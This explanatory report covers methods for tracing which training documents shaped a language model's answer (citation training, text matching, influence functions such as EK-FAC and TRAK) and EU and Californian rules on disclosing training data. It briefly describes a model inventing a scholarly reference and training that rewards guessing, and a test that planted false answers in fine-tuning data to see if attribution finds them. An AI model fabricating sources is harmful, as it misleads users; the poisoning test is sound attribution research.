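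They trained a small, 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents. They used questions about half of the documents to teach it to give an identifier with each answer, then tested it on the other half. When the identifier had appeared after every sentence in the training documents, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly. For 47.3% of those correct answers, its first choice of identifier was correct too. That share fell to 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers.

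Inserting the identifier only once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Khalifa and colleagues suspect the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to its individual facts. Repeating the identifier avoided this but made the training text about 80% longer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried this with more realistic documents, using titles as identifiers. Their collection of about 390 million tokens included Wikipedia articles, other web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents. Just adding the title to the end of each passage did not work well. They then generated questions and answers that linked titles to facts in both directions, which added about seven times as much text as the original collection. The table shows what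 share of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct.

| Documents | Title added to each passage | Questions and answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Other web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

For the first two rows, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two, the citation had to point to the document the question was based on, so a different paper that also supported the answer would have counted as wrong.

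The extra training helped a lot, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. A model with 14 billion parameters did better, with 30.8% to 40.9% of citations correct. In a separate experiment with only the fictional documents, the 7-billion-parameter model named the title 95.2% of the time when given the full document, but only 54.2% when given a question and its own answer. It had memorised each document's title, but often failed to link a single fact to that title.

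Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which got 23.0% of its citations right for Wikipedia and none for the other web pages or the papers. The comparison is unfair for the web pages, because a language model had written titles for pages that lacked good ones, and GPT-4.1 could not have known those titles.

Both teams used software to prevent the model from inventing identifiers. As the model writes an identifier, the software allows only tokens that continue one on the list. The cited document therefore always exists, but it may be the wrong one. In one example, a model correctly explained why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a document about the far right in Canada three times. In another, it answered a question about Boston's digital divide by citing "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounded relevant but didn't contain the answer.

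Without this restriction, models can produce invalid identifiers. Huang and colleagues discarded about 5% of the generated questions and answers that drew on several documents because they contained invalid identifiers, even though the models that wrote them could read the documents.

Even a valid identifier may not help a reader. If a language model wrote a page's title, the reader needs the developer's list to find the page. The collection also included 7,593 documents that GPT-4o wrote, because Huang and colleagues could not find web pages to support some of the training answers. A citation to one of these would lead to a real entry in the training data, but not to independent evidence.

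A correct citation is good evidence of where the model learned a fact only if the model had no other source for it, as with the fictional documents. The model had probably been trained on many of the Wikipedia facts before Huang and colleagues attached titles to them. Whether the cited document influenced the answer is a separate question and is harder to test.

Nobody knows how well this would work at full scale. OLMo's training data are about 12,000 times larger than this collection, and adding seven times as much text to them would mean generating about 32 trillion tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the method only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. This would take less computation and make the citations more useful, but facts the model learned from other sources would have no identifier.

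Retrieval works better than memory when a good search tool is available. On the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues' model answered 31.9% of questions correctly from memory, while a system with good retrieval answered 62.2% correctly. With poor retrieval, that system answered only 19.8% correctly, so naming documents from memory may still be useful as a fallback.

### Who can run the search

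Text matching requires the output and the training data, but not the model's parameters. Anyone can do it for OLMo, but only the developer can do it for most commercial models because, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, the major developers keep the origins of their data secret.

A developer could run OLMoTrace on its own training data, and cost is probably not a major obstacle, since tracing OLMo's outputs needed only modest hardware. A more serious drawback, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tool could expose copyrighted, personal or toxic material in the data. A developer could search privately and publish only the results, but outsiders would then have to trust that the index was complete.

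Outsiders can also search open collections of web text, which probably overlap with what closed models trained on. A match there shows that the text was public, but not that a particular developer used it.

Another option is to choose a document and test whether a closed model reproduces it. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), researchers gave models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write their own versions. Some of the originals came from a 2019 conference and were probably in the models' training data, but the GPT models did not reproduce them. The generated papers did share some text with the originals, including the full reference to a 2016 paper on splitting words into smaller units. This method can detect copying from a suspected source, but it can't find the source of an arbitrary claim.

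## Estimating which training documents shaped an answer

Text matching can't show whether the model would have answered differently without a given document. Measuring that would require training the model with and without the document, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the probability that each version gives to the answer. The difference is the document's influence, which is positive if the document made the answer more likely and negative if it made the answer less likely.

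Researchers usually compare log-probabilities, because the log-probability of a long answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) use the same comparison to judge methods that need less computation. A good method should predict what the model would output after training on a different selection of the same data.

### What retraining would cost

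*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 6.7 billion parameters at about $2,700, and one with 400 to 800 billion at $20 million to $100 million. If a developer trained the smaller model on C4, a public collection of English web text with 365 million passages, retraining it without each passage in turn would cost about a trillion dollars.

Retraining once per passage wouldn't be enough either. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same documents in the same order, and got different results. They attributed this to noise from spreading the work across many processors. A single page among hundreds of millions will usually have a smaller effect than that noise, so a developer would need to average over many runs.

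A more efficient method is to train models on random subsets of the data and use regression to work out what each document contributes. This works well for small models, but Park and colleagues estimate that it can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

### The shortcut, step by step

Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on one trained model. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. The calculation changes a document's weight in training very slightly and works out what would follow. It uses these quantities:

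- **θ** stands for all the model's parameters.
- **L(z)** is the loss on document z, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to its text. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all N documents.
- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of that loss. It is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases.
- **H**, the Hessian, is a table with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry gives how fast the slope of the average loss for one parameter changes as another parameter increases.
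- **f** is the log-probability of the answer, and **∇f** is its gradient.

The first step is to give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε × L(z). The parameters settle at a new minimum, a small distance Δθ from the old one.

At any minimum the slope is zero. The average loss had zero slope at the old minimum, so at the new one its slope is approximately HΔθ. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z), and the two must cancel:

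HΔθ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

H⁻¹, the inverse of H, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. The same push moves them less where the average loss curves sharply.

Next, multiply each parameter's shift by its effect on the answer and add up the results:

change in f ≈ ∇f · Δθ ≈ −ε ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Each document has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N. The estimated change in the answer's log-probability is then (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

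### A model with one parameter

A hypothetical model can only complete the sentence "The Space Needle was built for the World's Fair of". It writes "1962" with probability p and "1961" otherwise. Its single parameter θ sets p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Ten training documents give the year, eight of them as 1962.

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.8, the share of documents with 1962. For a document with 1962, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) = −0.2. For a document with 1961, it is p = 0.8. H is a single number, p(1 − p) = 0.16. The answer is "1962", so f = log p and its gradient is 1 − p = 0.2.

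The estimate for removing one of the 1962 documents is therefore 1/10 × 0.2 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = −0.025. This model is simple enough to check by retraining:

| Removed | Estimated change in log p | Estimated p | p after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document with 1962 | −0.025 | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| One document with 1961 | +0.100 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| All eight documents with 1962 | −0.200 | 65.5% | 0% |

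The shortcut is accurate for removing one document but very wrong for removing all eight, because it assumes that removing the last has the same effect as removing the first. If 8,000 of 10,000 documents contained 1962, the estimate for each would shrink to −0.000025, even though the model learned the year only from those documents.

### From one parameter to 52 billion

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 128 million terabytes, so inverting H directly is infeasible.

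The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and a large network may have many equally good minima, in which case H may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues therefore used a related measure of curvature that is never negative, and added a small constant along its diagonal so that it always has an inverse.

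With this fix, the result instead estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit document z better or worse while keeping its parameters and outputs close to their current values. A new training run without z could produce a quite different model.

Grosse and colleagues made the calculation manageable by treating each layer of the network separately and approximating its part of the table with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. This approximation, called EK-FAC, let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they included only one type of layer in the calculation.

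Grosse and colleagues still had to compute the gradients of the training documents. Computing all of them would cost as much as pretraining, which they put at millions of dollars, and they would have to do it again for each answer. Instead, they either preselected 10,000 sequences that shared words with the question and answer, or scanned at least 10 million sequences for many answers at once. Either way, they could have missed the most influential documents.

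TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, compresses each gradient with random projections and treats the model as roughly linear around its trained parameters. On an image test and a text classification test, it was as accurate as a method that trains thousands of models, and 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds, through mathematical analysis, that the linear approximation introduces a substantial error but still separates very influential documents from unimportant ones. It also finds that too much compression can lose that distinction.

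TRAK performed much worse when it had to search more text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* measured how highly TRAK ranked sentences stating a given fact, using a score that equals 1 if such a sentence always ranks first. TRAK scored 0.401 when searching about 300 sentences and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million. The same paper introduced TrackStar, which scales every gradient to the same length so that long documents with large gradients no longer dominate the ranking. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers and saves it for later questions. The index for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

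Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compressed gradients much further in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. They reduced one gradient of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes. They first summarised the gradient in far fewer numbers, which saved the most space, and then stored little more than the sign of each number.

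| Work | Largest language model | Text searched | How the researchers checked the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | A fraction of the pretraining data | Against small adjustments to a trained model with 810 million parameters |
| Park and colleagues | 300 million | Sentences used to fine-tune the model on facts | By retraining small image and text classifiers |
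| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens of C4 | By training for one more step on the documents found |
| Heo and colleagues | 32 billion | Post-training examples | By retraining GPT-2, and against EK-FAC for larger models |

Heo and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second per example on one recent processor. At that rate, the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would take 25 years on one processor, or a week on 1,300, and the index would fill about 370 terabytes. Pretraining documents are probably longer than the examples Heo and colleagues used, so the actual time would be longer. The index would be a serious expense, but a developer would build it once, not for every answer.

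No one has confirmed the estimates for a model with billions of parameters by retraining it without individual pretraining documents. For their larger models, Heo and colleagues measured only how closely their rankings matched those of EK-FAC, which is itself an approximation.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

The documents that most influence a factual answer often don't state the fact. The TrackStar study used 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and retrieved ten passages from C4 for each. It compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods: BM25, which matches keywords, and Gecko, which compares meanings. Software judged whether each passage stated the fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the correct answer's probability rose.

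| Method | Facts for which at least one of the ten passages stated the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding evidence, while the passages TrackStar found had two and a half times as much effect on the model.

Some of the influential passages could reasonably support a guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. Their shared first name alone suggests Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch man's native language, the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Other results look like noise. The top passage for "Cadillac was formed in the city of Detroit" advertised a podcast about comics.

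The extra training step is an imperfect test of influence because it measures what a passage adds to a finished model. If the model has already learned a fact thoroughly from a passage, training on it again will change little, and the passage will look unimportant. Removing the passages and retraining the model is a better test.

Nadkarni and colleagues did this for short stretches of training with two OLMo models. They picked facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France, and replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both names (here, "Paris" and "France"). Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name eliminated the learning, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Some of the accuracy that remained after the narrower replacement may have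 come from earlier training, which they left unchanged.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models from scratch on Wikipedia, so the models couldn't have learned the facts from earlier training. The model trained on everything answered about 660 of 3,221 multiple-choice questions correctly. Another model was trained without the sentences that named both halves of a fact, or that named only one half if that name was fairly rare. It still answered roughly 400 of those 660 correctly. Some of these answers were probably lucky or educated guesses, but educated guesses also come from training documents, and those documents don't state the fact.

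They then asked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences when a fact did depend on them. Using a close relative of EK-FAC, they found that only 19% of the ten most influential sentences named both halves of the fact, while 66% named just one. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The method did better on grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the relevant pattern.

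A fact can also reach the model through another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed Persian sentences that named both halves of a fact, and the model still got many of those facts right in Persian.

### When fifty documents teach the same fact

These experiments don't show how much of the gap is real and how much comes from bad estimates. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, separated the two by inventing facts that could not have been in a model's earlier training data, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about these functions. Any correct answer had to come from those documents, so a good attribution method should rank them highest.

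When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. When irrelevant documents phrased like the test question were added, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names. In this case, at least, the influence methods missed documents that had shaped the answers.

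The one-parameter model shows part of the reason. The gradient for a document with 1962 is −(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, so the documents that taught the model best get the smallest scores. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss, −log p, with −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the factor of 1 − p. They also scored each document by its ten most relevant tokens instead of averaging over all of them, because usually only a few words in a document state the fact.

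In one setting, the simplest method found 1% of the right documents with neither change, about a third with either one, and 100% with both. Across several methods and settings, the gains were 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also improved results on an older set of real facts, and Yu and colleagues checked those results by retraining.

So the low scores in earlier work partly reflect poor choices that researchers can fix. But better estimates won't remove the whole gap, because the retraining experiments didn't use influence functions and still showed that models could answer without the sentences that named both halves of a fact.

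### Too many documents to name

Grosse and colleagues found that influence is very uneven but still spread across a huge number of documents. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence on the answers they studied. One per cent of OLMo's training documents would be 32 million.

Individual scores were small. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. In the eight answers the researchers charted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They conclude that these answers came from the combined effect of many examples.

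An investigator could add up the scores for a group, such as all the pages from one publisher. The total would be more useful for questions of payment than a list of millions of pages. But adding up scores failed for the eight 1962 documents, and a newspaper's pages repeat the same facts many times. Two publishers that both reported the date could each have a score near zero, because the model would have learned the date from the other. Retraining a smaller model without the whole group would be a better test.

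### Different methods, different documents

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating H, training that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting data.

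Influence estimates have done better in small, controlled tests. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false answers in a model's fine-tuning data, replacing "Italy" with "Canada". Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and retraining reduced the false answers more than removing examples chosen by simpler methods. This is closer to finding a bad batch of training data than to tracing an ordinary fact, because the false answer had few sources and the fine-tuning set was small.

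Other methods measure something slightly different. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes training a model briefly towards an answer and then away from it, and ranking documents by how much the loss on them changes. There is no reason to expect the same ranking from EK-FAC. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

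A developer facing a demand for payment would have reason to prefer a method that spreads influence thinly, while a publisher would have reason to prefer one that concentrates it. Fixing the method in advance would stop each side from picking the one that suits it, but wouldn't make the method accurate. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation or to blaming the wrong data.

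### Post-training and text written by models

Grosse and colleagues studied only pretraining. Their results help explain how the model became able to give an answer, which the researchers distinguish from why a finished assistant gave that answer over others.

Heo and colleagues' method covers post-training examples that pair questions with model answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to trace because the model learns from scores for its own answers, and there may be no human document to trace them to.

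Synthetic training data cause a similar problem. Hohensinner and colleagues note that training on text from another model adds a second layer of unknown sources. If the most influential document is an article that GPT-4o wrote, an investigator would need GPT-4o's training data to trace the answer further. A developer can record which model wrote which text. That would at least identify the model, but it wouldn't give anyone outside OpenAI access to GPT-4o's training data.

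### Tracing the invented RFM paper

Only OpenAI could apply this calculation to GPT-4.1's invented RFM paper, because it requires both the model's parameters and its training data. OpenAI would first set f to the log-probability of the reference, given Niimi's request. It could also score the title, the authors and the journal separately, since their log-probabilities add up to that of the whole reference.

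The closest evidence about what this would find comes from the TrackStar study, which traced 1,592 wrong answers. Only 7.1% of the most influential passages stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were actually acceptable. For example, the model wrote that Ricky Gervais works as an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

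For the RFM paper, the list would probably include citations of the real article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, reference lists with other papers from the same journal, and pages about customer data. It might also include post-training examples that answer a request for papers with a neat list. None of these documents would cite the RFM paper itself, unless the training data already contained the same invented reference.

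A regulator with this list would learn that OpenAI had trained on those documents, which a training data record would establish more simply, and would get an estimate of which groups of documents made this wording more likely. Checking the estimate would require access to the model and the data, and probably retraining a smaller model on altered data.

The list would not show that the paper is invented. A correct reference has influential documents too, and they might differ only in including exact copies of the reference, which a text search could find with much less computation. Influence measures only what makes an answer more or less likely. In the one-parameter model, the calculation works equally well for 1961 and 1962, whichever year is right.

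Removing the influential documents might not have prevented the error either. Without the article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, GPT-4.1 might well have invented a paper with a different title. A regulator who wants to know why the model invented a paper at all should use a different f, such as the log-probability of replying that it can't name a reliable source. The documents that lowered that probability could include post-training examples in which the model gets credit for guessing. OpenAI could change those examples and test whether the model then invented fewer references, without identifying where any particular title came from.

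## Legal duties to disclose training data

Text matching and influence estimates both require the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. A government can order the developer to disclose information about the data, but how much outsiders learn depends on how detailed the disclosure is.

The least detailed disclosure is a summary of the training data, which might mention scientific papers and general web pages. A more detailed disclosure would list each work, such as the 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee if GPT-4.1 was trained on it. The most detailed disclosure would record when the developer copied each work, from where and with what permission, and possibly how much the work affected the model.

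*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), in which a US court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner. The court also held that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not fair use. Disclosing only the titles of the books would not show which copies were pirated.

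The main laws in force, in the European Union and California, require only a summary.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. General-purpose models include those behind ChatGPT. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements the Act.

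Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so it was never meant to be a list of works.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) give the timetable in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could start enforcing it on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the model that invented the RFM paper, in April 2025, so its summary isn't due until then.

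The template is six pages long and has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the size of the training data in broad ranges. The second covers sources: public datasets, private datasets, web pages collected by crawlers (programs that download pages automatically), users' data and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that providers must also list the websites that supplied the most data.

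Providers were slow to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and had found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. They also found no official guidance on how outsiders should judge whether a summary is good enough, so they devised 242 measures. The first versions of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July, respectively, a few days before enforcement could begin.

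### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's EU release. It shows that a provider can fill in nearly every box and still reveal little.

OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the template's top range. The range below it runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so two models in that range could differ ten-thousandfold in the amount of text. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It describes the rest in general terms, such as "scientific and technical content", and says its private datasets cover "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

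The template also calls for the most relevant domain names the provider crawled. OpenAI instead gives categories, including "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", and names no websites. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement as Pinsent Masons describes it, although whether OpenAI complies is for the AI Office and the courts to decide.

Some entries are more informative. OpenAI collected the newest training data no later than 6 August 2026. It generated some of the synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with specialised models it doesn't name, including models from other companies. An investigator might therefore trace one of Astra's answers to a document written by an unidentified model.

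### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its copyright chapter mainly concerns a separate duty, in Article 53(1)(c), to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the copyright holder has not reserved the right.

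Companies that sign the code agree to respect these reservations, including instructions in robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid. They also agree not to bypass paywalls, to disclose which crawlers they use, and to provide a contact point for complaints. The code encourages but doesn't require them to publish a summary of their copyright policy. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra confirms that the company has signed the code.

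The complaints procedure requires a complaint to be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", but an author has little to substantiate it with if the public summary doesn't name any works. Kochetkov also notes that the code requires no independent audit, and that the only sanction for breaking it is enforcement under the AI Act.

### California's AB 2013

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before making a generative AI system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including older models whose EU summaries aren't due yet.

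The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- how many data points there are, which developers can give as a range, and of what types
- whether any of the data are protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
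- whether they include personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence. California amended it in 2025, but judging by the version in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, the only change to this part of the law was a grammatical correction.

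An earlier draft of the law, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), would have required developers to define each category of data and give "sample values", so readers could have seen a little of the data. The final law requires only a description of the types of data.

The committee's analysis also argues that transparency about training data helps with "addressing hallucinations", but doesn't explain how. The research on why models invent references points to facts that are rare in the training data and to post-training and tests that reward guessing. None of the twelve items covers how often a fact appears in the data, or whether the developer rewarded the model for saying "I don't know".

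OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It gives the size of the data as "trillions of tokens" and acknowledges that some of the data may be under copyright. It says data collection began in about 2018, whereas OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a start date of around March 2013 for crawled content. The earlier date might refer to when a page was first saved and the later one to when OpenAI obtained it, but neither document explains the difference.

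*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's comparison of the first disclosures, found Anthropic's more structured and detailed than OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic said it gathers public web content with a general-purpose crawler. But neither company identified specific datasets, and the law doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and that California's Department of Justice has requested money for enforcement.

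### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to block enforcement of AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that California is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that forcing it to give up trade secrets amounts to taking its property. It also argues that the law is too vague. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists the claims as falling under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

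California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replies that the law requires only facts that help consumers choose between products. He called this "classic commercial speech" in a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). US courts generally give governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech. The state also argues that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supports California. It argued that the law doesn't appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech, according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

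A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even if xAI loses, the lower court must still decide whether the law is constitutional.

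### Proposals to identify individual works

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on 10 March 2026 that, as Kochetkov describes it, calls for an itemised list of all the copyrighted content a developer has trained on, rather than just a summary. The list would also cover later uses of that content, including fine-tuning, retrieval and inference (running the finished model to produce answers).

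The part about retrieval comes closest to a traceability rule, because a system can record which documents it fetches. However, under the wording Kochetkov quotes, a company would only have to disclose which works it has used, not match them to individual answers. The resolution is a non-binding request to the Commission, which had not begun a corresponding legislative procedure when Kochetkov wrote.

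Disclosures under two bills in the US Congress would also identify individual works. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use a subpoena to obtain records showing whether a developer had used their works. The CLEAR Act would require developers to file a notice for each work, and the US Copyright Office would publish the notices in a database. Kochetkov, whose collection of documents runs to June 2026, lists both bills as pending. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to publish separate records of the data they use in training and in inference, and to update the inference record monthly. It was a discussion draft that nobody had introduced in Congress.

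The US bills give rights to copyright owners, and academic authors commonly transfer copyright to a publisher. If Fader, Hardie and Lee did so, the publisher could probably use the TRAIN Act to ask about their 2005 article, but the three of them might not have that right.

The UK government's 2026 report on copyright and AI confirms that no British law requires developers to publish information about the copyright works they use. In 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on works unless the owners opted out. It no longer prefers that approach, but it has not chosen another. For now it promises to work with experts on best practice for disclosing training data. Of the artists surveyed for the accompanying impact assessment, 22% reported that AI developers had used their work and 63% weren't sure.

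### Evidence without a disclosure duty

Copyright holders have obtained some evidence through lawsuits instead. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics, the evidence came from prompting the chatbot. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, without needing OpenAI to disclose any training data. It held that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover this memorisation.

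This method works only when a model has memorised enough of a work to repeat it, so a developer may still have used a text that the model doesn't repeat. The RFM reference is weak evidence too, because GPT-4.1 could have learned the title of Fader, Hardie and Lee's article from other papers' reference lists without training on the article itself.

In another US case, *In re OpenAI*, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with details that could identify users removed. Chat logs can reveal copied passages or invented references in a model's answers, but they don't show what was in its training data.

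Even when a court obtains a list of works from a developer, the list may be incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used for training. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me". Unlike the plaintiffs in that case, a member of the public reading a summary under AB 2013 has no opportunity to challenge it in court.

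### Trade secrets and a confidential audit

Developers object that their choice of data is one of their main advantages over competitors. xAI argued in its complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", and later that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Goodwin adds that how a company selects, combines and cleans its data may be as valuable as the data.

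The argument that disclosure would help competitors is strongest against a public list of every work, which would save them much expensive experimentation. It is much weaker against telling one author whether a developer used one article, since a competitor would learn almost nothing from the answer. OpenAI opposes this narrower disclosure too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, the company's copyright policy counsel, urged state lawmakers not to require it.

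Kochetkov proposes a way around the objection. The developer would keep an unpublished record of every work it takes in, the legal basis for using it, and the date. An independent auditor would inspect the record in confidence and report to the regulator, while authors and researchers would see only aggregate figures. The proposal is modelled on a French competition case involving Google, in which an independent trustee checked whether the company was keeping its commitments to publishers.

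The French case also shows how an audit can fail. The trustee found that Google never gave publishers an explanation that would let them understand how it calculated its payment offers. The competition authority treated any commitment the trustee couldn't verify as broken. An AI regulator could do the same, so that developers would not benefit from keeping poor records.

The Senate committee's analysis of AB 2013 quotes research that found many companies don't document their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal or copyrighted material. Because a developer's record may be poor, an auditor would need access to the data as well. With a search tool such as infini-gram, the auditor could quickly look for a sample of known works in the data and compare the results with the record.

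A confidential audit answers most of the trade-secret objection, but authors who see only aggregate figures still won't know whether the developer used their work. The auditor could answer that question, yes or no, for anyone who can show that they wrote or own a work. This would reveal very little to competitors, though Kochetkov doesn't propose it.

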